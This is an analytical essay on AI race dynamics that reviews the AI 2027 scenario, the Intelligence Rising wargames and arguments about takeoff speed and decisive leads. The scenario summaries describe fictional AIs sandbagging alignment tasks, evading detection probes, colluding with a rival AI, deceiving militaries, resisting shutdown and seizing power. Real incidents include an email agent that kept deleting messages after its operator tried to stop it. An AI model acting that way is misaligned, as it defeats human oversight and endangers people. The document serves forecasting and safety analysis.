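Mathematical models of a race represent the teams only as numbers, whereas scenario writers try to describe the people who would have to decide whether to keep going, the evidence they would have and the rival they would fear. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this month by month for a race between an American company and a Chinese one.

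AI 2027 combines a fast takeoff with a failure of coordination. In its scenario, an AI that can replace the best programmers appears in March 2027, and if nobody slows down, an AI far better than people at every mental task follows in December. AI 2027 says this progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower, and at the slow end it would count as a gradual takeoff.

### How the lead changes

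The leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, and other companies are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its AI systems mainly to speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its American competitors and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company. The story gives this speedup as a multiple, where 10 means that OpenBrain improves its training methods as much in one month as it would have in ten months without AI.

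In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. The Chinese government starts merging its companies' research into one project and plans to steal an OpenBrain model. Its spies expect only one chance, so they wait for a better model than the current one. In February 2027 they steal Agent-2 in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

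| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | How much AI speeds up research |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | OpenBrain: 1.5 times, as of early 2026 |
| February 2027 | Steals Agent-2 | OpenBrain: 3 times |
| August 2027 | Two months behind | OpenBrain: 25 times; DeepCent: 10 times |
| November 2027, if the race continues | Three months behind | Not stated |
| December 2027, if OpenBrain slows down | Level | Similar on both sides |
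| February 2028, if OpenBrain slows down | Close behind | OpenBrain: 200 times; DeepCent: 150 times |

The theft narrows the lead in calendar time, but by then each month of lead represents more research progress. Six months of research at 1.5 times the ordinary pace produce nine months' worth of progress in training methods, while two months at 25 times the ordinary pace produce more than four years' worth. DeepCent also has only half of OpenBrain's computing power, so it begins to fall behind again once it has to train its own successors to the stolen model.

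### The vote

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September 2027, and it is better at AI research than any person. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, regardless of what OpenBrain wants, and it plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence of this, but all of it is indirect:

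- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been putting effort into doing them badly.
- Probes that monitor the system's internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. The probes also give false alarms.
- Tests on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned show that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove this kind of scheming.

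OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until the team knows more. Company leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The committee hears both sides and votes 6–4, to continue in one ending and to slow down in the other.

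If they continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November the Chinese leader, who fears both misaligned AI and losing the race, offers large concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he refuses the offer. By early 2028 only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two systems have different goals but agree to help each other against people. Each convinces its country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries give AI systems control of new factories and weapons. The systems later arrange a peace that serves their own goals. In 2030 the AI that enforces this peace kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

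If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated copies about the same past work, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead. The President makes five other American companies give up their projects and sell most of their computers to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 percent to 50. By January 2028 OpenBrain has a system that is actually aligned.

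DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned but is afraid of falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that doesn't work. In July DeepCent-2 secretly tells OpenBrain's newest system, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China and proposes a deal in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The two design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce these terms, and both countries install it under what the Chinese leadership believes is an ordinary peace treaty.

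In both endings, the AI systems reach the kind of agreement that the two governments could not. In the slower ending, American and Chinese diplomats meet in December 2027 and consider a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate. Their engineers think verification could work, but neither government trusts the other enough, so they do nothing. Seven months later the two AI systems settle everything without trusting each other, because they can build an enforcer that neither side can later overrule. A rival AI therefore protects people only if it would rather expose its competitor than share the gains with it.

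### Where the rival changes a decision

DeepCent's presence affects most of the important human decisions in the story.

| Decision | What fear of the rival adds | What would remain without any rival |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI mainly to speed up AI research | A reason to get ahead before DeepCent and American competitors do | Profit and scientific ambition |
| Put Agent-4 in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity | Fear of Chinese spies | Ordinary criminals, against whom a weaker system might be enough |
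| Keep using Agent-4 after the warnings | The belief that pausing would hand China the lead | Inconclusive evidence and overconfidence |
| Refuse a pause in November 2027 | The hope of a decisive victory over China | Nobody to negotiate with |
| Give AI systems control of weapons production | Fear of Chinese weapons | Very little |
| Build Safer-4 although some researchers beg for more time | DeepCent close behind | Impatience for the benefits |

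The catastrophe might still have happened without a rival. Agent-4's misalignment comes from its training, and OpenBrain might have trained it in much the same way to make money. A company with no rivals could also have dismissed such ambiguous evidence. But if two of the six who voted to continue had changed their minds, the committee would have voted 6–4 to slow down. DeepCent's closeness was one of the two main arguments against slowing down, and it may well have decided two votes.

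Without China, OpenBrain would still have American competitors. In July 2027 they release systems close to what OpenBrain had in January, so they trail by about six months. In the slower ending, an aligned system comes three months after the vote. OpenBrain could take that long and stay ahead if its lead were six months, but not if it were two. On the story's timings, the theft of Agent-2 makes caution look likely to lose OpenBrain its lead.

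Those three months also reflect an assumption about how hard alignment is, and the race would matter less if the problem were much easier or much harder. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* therefore has two causes, a technical failure and a refusal to stop and repair it. The rival makes stopping harder but not impossible, since the same committee slows down in the other ending, where DeepCent is just as close.

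The bargain between the AI systems matters less to the catastrophe than its place in the plot suggests, because people have probably lost control before the systems make it. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control, and Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make their agreement after that. The agreement affects how the two systems divide power between them.

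### A lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, used a similar scenario in 2024 to argue that the United States should stay ahead of China. His essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that automated researchers could compress about a decade of progress in training methods into a year or less. He feared that China would steal American companies' secrets, and wanted the companies to improve their security and the government to take a leading role in building superintelligence. He argued that a lead of two years instead of two months would let the United States use some of that time to work on safety.

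This reasoning fits the race models, where a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win, but it assumes that the leader will want to be careful. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is three months ahead when China offers to stop, the same time it takes to produce an aligned system in the slower ending. American leaders could have taken that time and kept their lead, but they treat the lead as a reason to press on. Neither Aschenbrenner's argument nor the scenario is evidence about which attitude real leaders would take.

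### Forty-three games

In role-play exercises, the people making the decisions don't control the plot. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024, and reviewed them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies.

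Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and may keep its plans secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. A team that builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game must roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

The games often went badly, and in similar ways. Companies told governments that safety was important while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side about to lose attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The best outcomes came from building trust over years and then agreeing to a treaty with strict verification, and even these usually ended with a roll of the dice.

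Several teams often built the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each team rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and a single unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome. If three teams each had an 80 percent chance of being safe, all three would be safe only 51 percent of the time. A world with several winners can therefore be more dangerous than a world with one, even if the winners never fight each other.

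No team ever delayed its final system because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included players who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to. The result is suggestive, but players lose very little by gambling in a game that is about to end, and they may also want to see what happens.

The other findings need similar caution. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, shared lessons with one another and then wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Some findings also follow from the rules. Governments usually struggled to keep up, which is to be expected because the designers arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early.

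The rules also affect how many winners there are. A facilitator can announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, which helps the trailing teams catch up. Because a turn lasts two years, two teams that would finish 18 months apart can appear to finish together. The events of 2027 in *AI 2027*, including the theft, the vote and the refused treaty, would all fit into half a turn. The games are therefore more informative about how people bargain and cheat than about whether one developer would pull ahead.

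### Who chooses the number of actors

The main criticism of both written scenarios and games is that the designer chooses how many actors there are and how far apart they start, and these choices largely determine the outcome. In AI 2027, the committee would have had little reason to hurry if DeepCent had been two years behind, and restraining any one company would have achieved less if three others had been level with OpenBrain.

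Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried adding other teams in early versions of the game, but those that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate the companies building it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. That is a fair reason for leaving out small countries, but it doesn't settle how many leading companies the game should include.

To support the size of DeepCent's initial gap, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the similarly capable o1. They judged the true gap to be wider, because OpenAI had probably had a comparable system for months before releasing one. AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises that they ran and comments from more than 100 people. They explored many other branches and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

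Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, defended the method in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but he thinks it is worth working out a specific hypothesis even if it is unlikely. This is a good defence of writing scenarios, though in making it he concedes much of the critics' case. A story can show that certain assumptions fit together and draw attention to a decision that nobody had thought about, such as whom to trust with cybersecurity, but it can't show how probable any of this is.

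The two endings also can't be used to test whether slowing down works. The group wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. For the slower ending, according to *AI 2027*, they asked what would most likely leave people in control. That ending succeeds because they were looking for a success, and they didn't recommend it as a plan. It also leaves enormous power with the few people who direct the AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

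They also describe the group's later recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a cautious decade of alignment work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted several companies in several countries to advance slowly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo said the companies should disclose everything except their trained models' numerical weights. So the group wants to remove the secrecy and the hurry, and doesn't think that having several developers in itself makes catastrophe likely.

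*Plan A* is open to the same criticism, because its writers could decide that the deal would hold. The diplomats in *AI 2027* fail to reach a deal even though their engineers believe that verification would work. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project also published Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which is about rivalry between AI systems. Several scenarios with different numbers of actors are more useful than one, because readers can see which conclusions change with the number.

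### How the predictions have done

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that pace held throughout, superintelligence would arrive about 49 months after the scenario's publication instead of 32, in spring 2029, and the time from the superhuman programmer to superintelligence would grow from nine months to about 14. These estimates are rough because the scenario's speed in 2027 depends on how much AI accelerates research, and progress in 2025 is weak evidence about that.

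The AI Futures Project had overestimated that acceleration. It later explained that it had made its estimate for early 2025 before the evaluation group METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. By its revised estimate, AI was helping researchers in late 2025 about as much as the group had originally thought it was helping them early that year. By contrast, one of the graders has since said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, and further ahead than at the time of the grading.

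None of these grades tests the story's predictions about coordination. The theft, the vote and the refused treaty are all set in 2027, and revenue figures can't show how a government would respond to an offer from its rival. Alignment is hard to grade too because, as one reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out, nobody can grade a prediction that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

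Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, which he wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, has been tested for longer. More than a year before the release of ChatGPT, he predicted training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step. *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of his errors. American restrictions on chip exports to China came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. His record is impressive on technology and more mixed on how people use it or respond to it. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on how people respond, since they begin with the same technology and diverge when ten committee members respond to the same ambiguous evidence.

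## How much time structural failures need

In *AI 2027*, people probably lose their last chance of keeping control nine months after AI overtakes the best programmers. In other stories about competition, the damage happens over years. The speed at which a structural failure could happen depends on how much of it requires people to act at their own pace.

### Durations in the published stories

Few of these stories give a full timetable, so the table below combines stated durations with those the events imply. It counts kinds of decision, so "automate widely" is one decision even if thousands of firms make it.

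| Story | Time it takes | Human decisions | When people can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | Minutes to days in Bostrom's fast case | One or two: build it, perhaps release it | After its intelligence explosion |
| Critch's Flash War | Not stated, but the war is very short | Two in each country: build a warning system, promise to retaliate | When a country retaliates |
| Critch's Flash Economy | One to two years | Two: build the software, share it | By year two |
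| *AI 2027*, race ending | Nine months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence; most people die in 2030 | About six, including the committee's vote | Probably the end of 2027 |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | About three years | Three: build AI, automate widely, respond poorly to warnings | No exact date; after people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones |
| Critch's Production Web | "A few years" to replace most workers; the rest has no dates | The same three | When people depend on factories they can't attack |
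| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Not stated | The same three | No identifiable point |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Not stated, but the final collapse is rapid | The same three | During a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack |
| Kokotajlo's single winner | Not stated; the takeoff is slow | Two: build AI, concentrate research in one project | When that project can defeat everyone else |
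| Gradual disempowerment | No timetable | Very many small ones | No identifiable point |

The word "gradual" is a poor guide to these durations, since it may mean only a handful of years, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The durations also depend on when an author starts counting. Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* centres on a world that goes from "kind of weird" to runaway technological change in three years. He thinks anything from three to 30 years is likely, depending largely on what counts as weird. Critch counts his Flash Economy from the day a company releases its software, which leaves out the research that made the software possible.

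A scenario that involves many decisions can be more likely than one that involves few. If a disaster requires mistakes by three governments, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of making one, the chance of disaster is 12.5 percent. But if any one of ten companies could start the disaster, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance is about 65 percent. Extra time helps when it gives people more chances to break a chain of mistakes, but it can hurt when a single mistake by anyone is enough to cause disaster.

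The point of no return also depends on the AI systems' goals. Systems that aim to make everything look good to people can't openly take over until they can control whatever people use to check on them. The Production Web's systems aim only for output, so they can act earlier, as soon as people can't stop them. Part 2 of *What failure looks like* has the earliest point of the three, other things being equal. Its systems have learned goals unrelated to their training, such as avoiding shutdown, and behave well until a crisis gives them an opportunity. So two equally fast takeoffs could leave people very different amounts of time.

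### What AI can speed up

AI can speed up research, programming and negotiation most easily, because these need little besides computers. It might also speed up its own adoption. Today, someone who introduces AI into a business often has to understand that business well. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects AI to take over that work too. A firm might then make a change in weeks that would once have taken its managers years, if the managers agreed to it.

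Factories are harder to speed up. In the second year of the Flash Economy, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes automated factories that take about six hours to assemble and each produce five more a day until their resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. If each factory instead took six months to make one copy, there would be 16 after two years. This assumption about construction time could account for most of the difference between a fast economic catastrophe and a slow one.

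The pace of elections, court cases and changes of habit depends mostly on people. The United States elects a president every four years, however quickly its companies automate. A lawsuit needs witnesses, lawyers and judges, and it usually goes through appeals. AI could draft the documents in minutes, but the parties would still have a right to be heard.

Most of these slow steps are part of the response to a failure rather than the failure itself. Opponents of an automated company may have to win a court case to stop it, and voters who dislike what is happening have to wait for an election. The company can keep trading in the meantime. A faster takeoff can therefore speed up the failure while leaving the response about as slow as before.

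Human thought is another slow step. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, machines can build better sensors for anything people already know how to measure. Safety improves further only when someone has a new idea about what might be going wrong, or recognises which frightening report is true. People have always done this slowly, and by the end of the story they are hopelessly slow compared with the automated economy.

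At an earlier stage, people could still shut the factories and let experts investigate. No country can do this alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and each has AI forecasts of what would happen if it tried. Rival governments would therefore have to reach an agreement before this stage ends. AI could help them draft one quickly, but they might still need years to trust it.

### A ten-year decline in two years

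Kulveit and colleagues don't say when each step in people's loss of influence would happen, so the ten-year timetable below is only an illustration. Compressing it into two years makes every step five times as fast.

| Step | Original end | Compressed end | Does it still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do most office work | Year 3 | Month 7 | Yes, if AI greatly speeds up research |
| Companies hand most decisions to AI | Year 6 | Month 14 | Partly; new firms can start without staff, but old ones must reorganise |
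| Governments come to depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages | Year 7 | Month 17 | Probably, if jobs disappear and existing taxes already cover profits |
| People stop learning the skills that AI has replaced | Year 8 | Month 19 | Only for new students; most adults still have theirs |
| Robots do most physical work | Year 9 | Month 22 | Only if machines can build factories very quickly |
| Governments restrict protest and political rights | Year 10 | Month 24 | Yes, if they use emergency powers |

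The political step could also happen fairly quickly. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies have changed radically within a few years before, with governments seizing property and revoking rights. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Wiblin in an interview how mass unemployment might lead to this. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no job to go to, they could protest all day, and he thinks a state that let them protest as freely as people can now would collapse. The state would also no longer need them to move about freely for work. Both reasons to restrict rights could arise within months of the job losses.

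Loss of skill hardly fits into two years. An accountant who lost her job last spring can still do accounts, and her former employer could hire her back. After ten years she might have forgotten much of what she knew, and few younger people would have learned it. The two-year version would therefore be easier to reverse for a while, as long as people still had enough control to try. It would also be much more visible, because many workers would lose their jobs in the same year and know why. That should make resistance easier to organise.

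Struggles over basic resources would probably come too late for either timetable. Duvenaud thinks there may be a long, comfortable period before people have to compete with machines for land or energy, though they might lose political power sooner. If serious scarcity began only after the economy had grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings, the economy would have to double about every ten weeks for scarcity to begin within two years.

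Gradual disempowerment can be dangerous before it is complete. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people lose some of their influence and then either fail at alignment or face a much faster takeover. If AI already ran the power stations and the army's supply lines, a hostile system could take control with far less ability than it would need today. Two years might be too short for gradual disempowerment to finish but long enough for it to weaken people's defences against other threats.

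### Whether a slower takeoff makes competition safer

A reply to Critch's post compares how much a slow takeoff would reduce different dangers. It has three steps:

1. Slow stories need bad coordination to last for years, while fast ones need it only briefly, because the AI systems turn dangerous suddenly.
2. A slower takeoff therefore lowers the danger from many systems, but the danger from a single system falls much further and eventually becomes minimal.
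3. If takeoff is slow enough, failures involving many systems are the larger part of the risk that remains.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in a fast takeoff, a single system has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and competition among many systems has a 20 percent chance. In a slow takeoff, the chances are 2 percent and 10 percent. If no catastrophe has both causes, the total risk falls from 60 percent to 12 percent, but the share from competition rises from a third to five sixths. Someone who expects a slow takeoff could therefore attribute most of the remaining risk to failed coordination and still be much less worried than someone who expects a fast one.

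This is the best argument for linking the coordination-centred view to a gradual takeoff. It depends on a gradual takeoff making other dangers smaller, and doesn't imply that competition needs one to do harm.

The second step is the weakest. More time reduces the danger from a single system mainly because developers can learn from the faults of earlier ones, but they can't learn from faults that never show up. If the colluding factory and auditors in Christiano's three-year story had looked further ahead, they would have expected people to catch them and waited until they were more powerful. Kokotajlo's slow takeoff with a single winner is another exception.

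Early accidents could also leave people less able to respond. If an AI adviser misled ministers into a ruinous policy, or autonomous weapons attacked a city, the public might demand strict controls, but it might equally stop trusting the government that would have to enforce them. A slow takeoff with many such accidents could end in a series of disasters, each making the next harder to prevent.

The first step also needs some evidence that people can coordinate badly for long enough. The reply describes the response to Covid-19, the lead-up to the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis as partial precedents that don't match exactly. The missile crisis lasted 13 days, so it is a better precedent for a fast failure than for one in which people ignore mounting evidence for ten years.

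### Restraint over nuclear weapons and inaction on climate

The earlier comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change also help in judging how long people could go on coordinating badly. The nuclear comparison works best if three things are true of AI:

- A smaller version of the disaster has already happened.
- The harm follows very soon after the decision that causes it.
- People are sure beforehand that the decision would be catastrophic.

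These conditions held fairly well for nuclear war after 1945. People had seen what the bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and once both superpowers had large arsenals, a leader who ordered an attack could expect retaliation within hours. The Production Web scenario meets none of the three conditions for most of its course. Its companies produce cheap goods for years before anyone starves, and no single act of automation looks catastrophic.

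Even the many near misses of the Cold War can be mildly reassuring. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, asks us to imagine a world where nuclear war would kill everyone and near misses usually led to war. Most survivors in that world would see few near misses in their past, because histories with many would have left no survivors. In our world, there seem to have been more near misses when arsenals were largest. Sandberg takes this as a sign that something was holding people back from war.

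That restraint sometimes depended on one person. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. In the automated version of Critch's Flash War, nobody can do what Petrov did. The nuclear record is therefore encouraging about crises in which people still make the final decision. It is much weaker evidence about a slow loss of influence, which may never produce a crisis.

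Climate change is closer to the slow economic stories, because the profits come before the damage and most of the damage falls on other people. How far the comparison holds for AI also depends on how well people understand what went wrong and how strongly the public reacts. AI might provoke a stronger reaction than carbon dioxide did, because it could put many voters out of work, and they wouldn't need a scientific model to see the cause.

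The climate example also suggests that a short failure story requires less incompetence than a long one. More than ten years passed between the first attention from top officials and the start of a scientific consensus, longer than Christiano's entire three-year story. People in that story could respond as quickly as they did to climate change and still be far too late. In a 30-year version, they would have to keep failing long after the danger was widely understood.

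So the first step of the reply to Critch is right about very slow takeoffs, since people would have to be remarkably stubborn to let a structural failure happen over 30 years. It is less convincing about takeoffs lasting a few years, because people may fail to prevent one in three years just by being as slow as usual.

### How much incompetence is plausible

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a March 2026 post by Ihor Kendiukhov, argues that most stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) failures make people too competent. These stories are meant to persuade sceptics that AI could defeat a sensible civilisation, so they portray the AI as extremely clever. Kendiukhov would like more stories in which a moderately capable AI faces a careless civilisation.

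He gives several examples of carelessness in the AI industry. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's reward signal. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep until the training run had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment connected an AI agent to her real email account. It started deleting messages and, despite her attempts to stop it, carried on until she ran to her computer.

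He extrapolates from these to larger failures. A government might order a company to switch off its safety filters because they made industry less competitive, or companies might refuse a safety technique that raised costs by 2 percent. Officials might play down early deaths. Some people might openly help an AI that was plainly hostile to humanity because they found it exciting or profitable. In such a world, an AI could work slowly on an engineered virus, with human help and even some public documentation, and nobody with the power to stop it would do so.

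Kendiukhov's examples make brief failures plausible, but slow takeoff scenarios depend on failures that last. The Meta director stopped her agent as soon as she reached the computer, and OpenAI's team noticed its mistake when the training run ended. Similar mistakes would be most dangerous in a fast takeoff, where one night's inattention might matter. To support a ten-year scenario, Kendiukhov would need more cases in which people knew about a serious fault and left it unfixed for years. His claim that a former OpenAI employee was fired after warning about poor security is closer to such a case, but it is a single account from one side of the dispute.

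Carelessness could also slow AI down. One commenter on the post imagined AI systems that were good at fraud and hacking but bad at writing secure code. These systems fill the internet with scams and faulty software, researchers can no longer trust their programs or chips, and people go back to paper. Advanced AI depends on chip factories and laboratories that work only when many other things go right, so a large disaster might halt its development while leaving many people alive. A civilisation that ignored the danger would still have to be competent enough to keep building more capable systems.

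Another commenter hoped that a damaging near miss would make organisations more careful. Whether that helps depends on how much time is left and how long a delay the near miss would cause. In a discussion of alignment, Christiano estimated that people would delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median case of catastrophe. Two more years would lengthen a three-year takeoff by two thirds, which might be enough to hold an election or negotiate a treaty, but would lengthen a 30-year takeoff by less than 7 percent.

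## Whether one developer can pull decisively ahead

Developers can go on competing during a takeoff only if none of them pulls too far ahead. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one might do so even in a gradual takeoff. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world if it chose to. He later withdrew his main argument because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, though he still thought this outcome was possible.

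### A thirty-year lead in three years

Kokotajlo began with Christiano's expectation that advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If progress is 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be enough.

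One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on trade with the world of 1939, including Soviet supplies that tsarist Russia couldn't have provided. The objection also applies to AI companies, since the one with the best model still has to buy chips and electricity from others.

Many people also doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it wouldn't need to if every project kept secrets. Suppose ten projects all use the same 1,000 published ideas. The leader also has 100 secret ideas, and each of the others has 50. The nine followers have up to 450 secrets between them, but they also hide these from one another, so each works with 1,050 ideas while the leader has 1,100. If having more ideas makes it easier to find new ones, the leader's stock of secrets also grows fastest.

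He didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 or 100 times as common, because people would still be running the companies. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but keeping secrets is harder for a whole economy than for a company. Followers could also pool their secrets, though he thought this would be difficult because so much AI research depends on a few people talking face to face.

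### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose AI research runs at ten times its former pace. A developer three months ahead then has a lead worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. But a follower on the same path still reaches each point three months after the leader.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how both can be true. Each developer starts at the former pace and doubles its pace every three months, and the follower starts three months after the leader. Progress is measured in months of work at the former pace.

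| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap in progress | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 months |
| 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 months |
| 9 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 3 months |
| 12 | 45 | 21 | 24 | 3 months |

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo corrected his earlier argument, which had treated a growing gap in ideas as a growing lead in time. He compared the developers to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Keeping secrets can therefore preserve a lead in time, but doesn't lengthen it.

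If most progress comes from published work, which helps both developers equally, a lead in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has secrets worth 12 months of progress, and new public discoveries then make both developers ten times as fast. The follower can catch up in little more than a month, and the leader would need secrets worth ten years of progress at the original pace to stay a year ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that this effect makes a decisive lead less likely the more widely progress is spread. He still thought that a company doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably win.

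Whether three months is enough depends on what the leader has to do. Breaking into a rival's computers might take days, while building an army of robots would require factories. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a country with a six-month lead in AI would probably gain a decisive advantage if that lead grew to centuries in weapons technology. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months or less. On the slow view, AI can't keep accelerating until machines also build the chips and everything else it needs. That takes years and is visible to outsiders, so rivals have more time to respond.

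It also matters who the leader is. Christiano accepted that a major state might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had in mind a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism, not war, probably after its own AI had taken over the company. This would need fewer factories than a war, but the company would still have to win over officials and voters, who can be slow to persuade.

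### How followers keep up

A follower knows from the leader's example that the next step is possible, and it can hire people who have already taken that step. The economist Raghuram Rajan, writing in Mint, expects a company that builds a fully self-improving model to gain only a month or two before others follow, perhaps with techniques that put them ahead. He thinks no company would dominate permanently unless it disabled or destroyed its competitors. That is a large exception, because a leader might be able to disable its competitors within that month or two.

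Some of the ways followers learn may not speed up with research. If research becomes ten times as fast, a researcher who has to wait three months between leaving the leading company and joining a rival will miss what used to be 30 months of progress. If hiring, spying and publishing also became ten times as fast, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a ten-year lead is now. Kokotajlo expected leaks to fall behind research to some extent, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. But a thief who steals a finished model gets all the progress in it at once, as the Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*.

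AI companies already keep some discoveries secret to avoid helping their rivals. When METR reported in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He gave safety as well as commercial reasons, but the secrecy keeps the information from rivals whatever the motive.

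The need for revenue makes it harder for a leading developer to keep its capabilities secret. Kokotajlo had assumed that a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years without selling much, as DeepMind had done. Rajan observes that training is now so expensive that companies are under pressure to show revenue soon. A company that needs customers has to release capable models, and rivals can study what those models do.

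### How close the developers are

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is usually no more than six months to a year. He had a reason to stress how close the race was, because according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he was explaining why postponing the training of Anthropic's next model by six weeks was a substantial step. Rajan wants AI companies to slow down and thinks they could do so safely, but he too puts Chinese models only a few months behind. He adds that the American companies regularly overtake one another. In November, for example, Google claimed first place on an index of coding agents with the last of four models it had released in about five weeks.

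Release dates can understate a developer's lead, because companies choose when to sell their models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Anyone who compared only the products on sale that spring would have underestimated Anthropic's progress.

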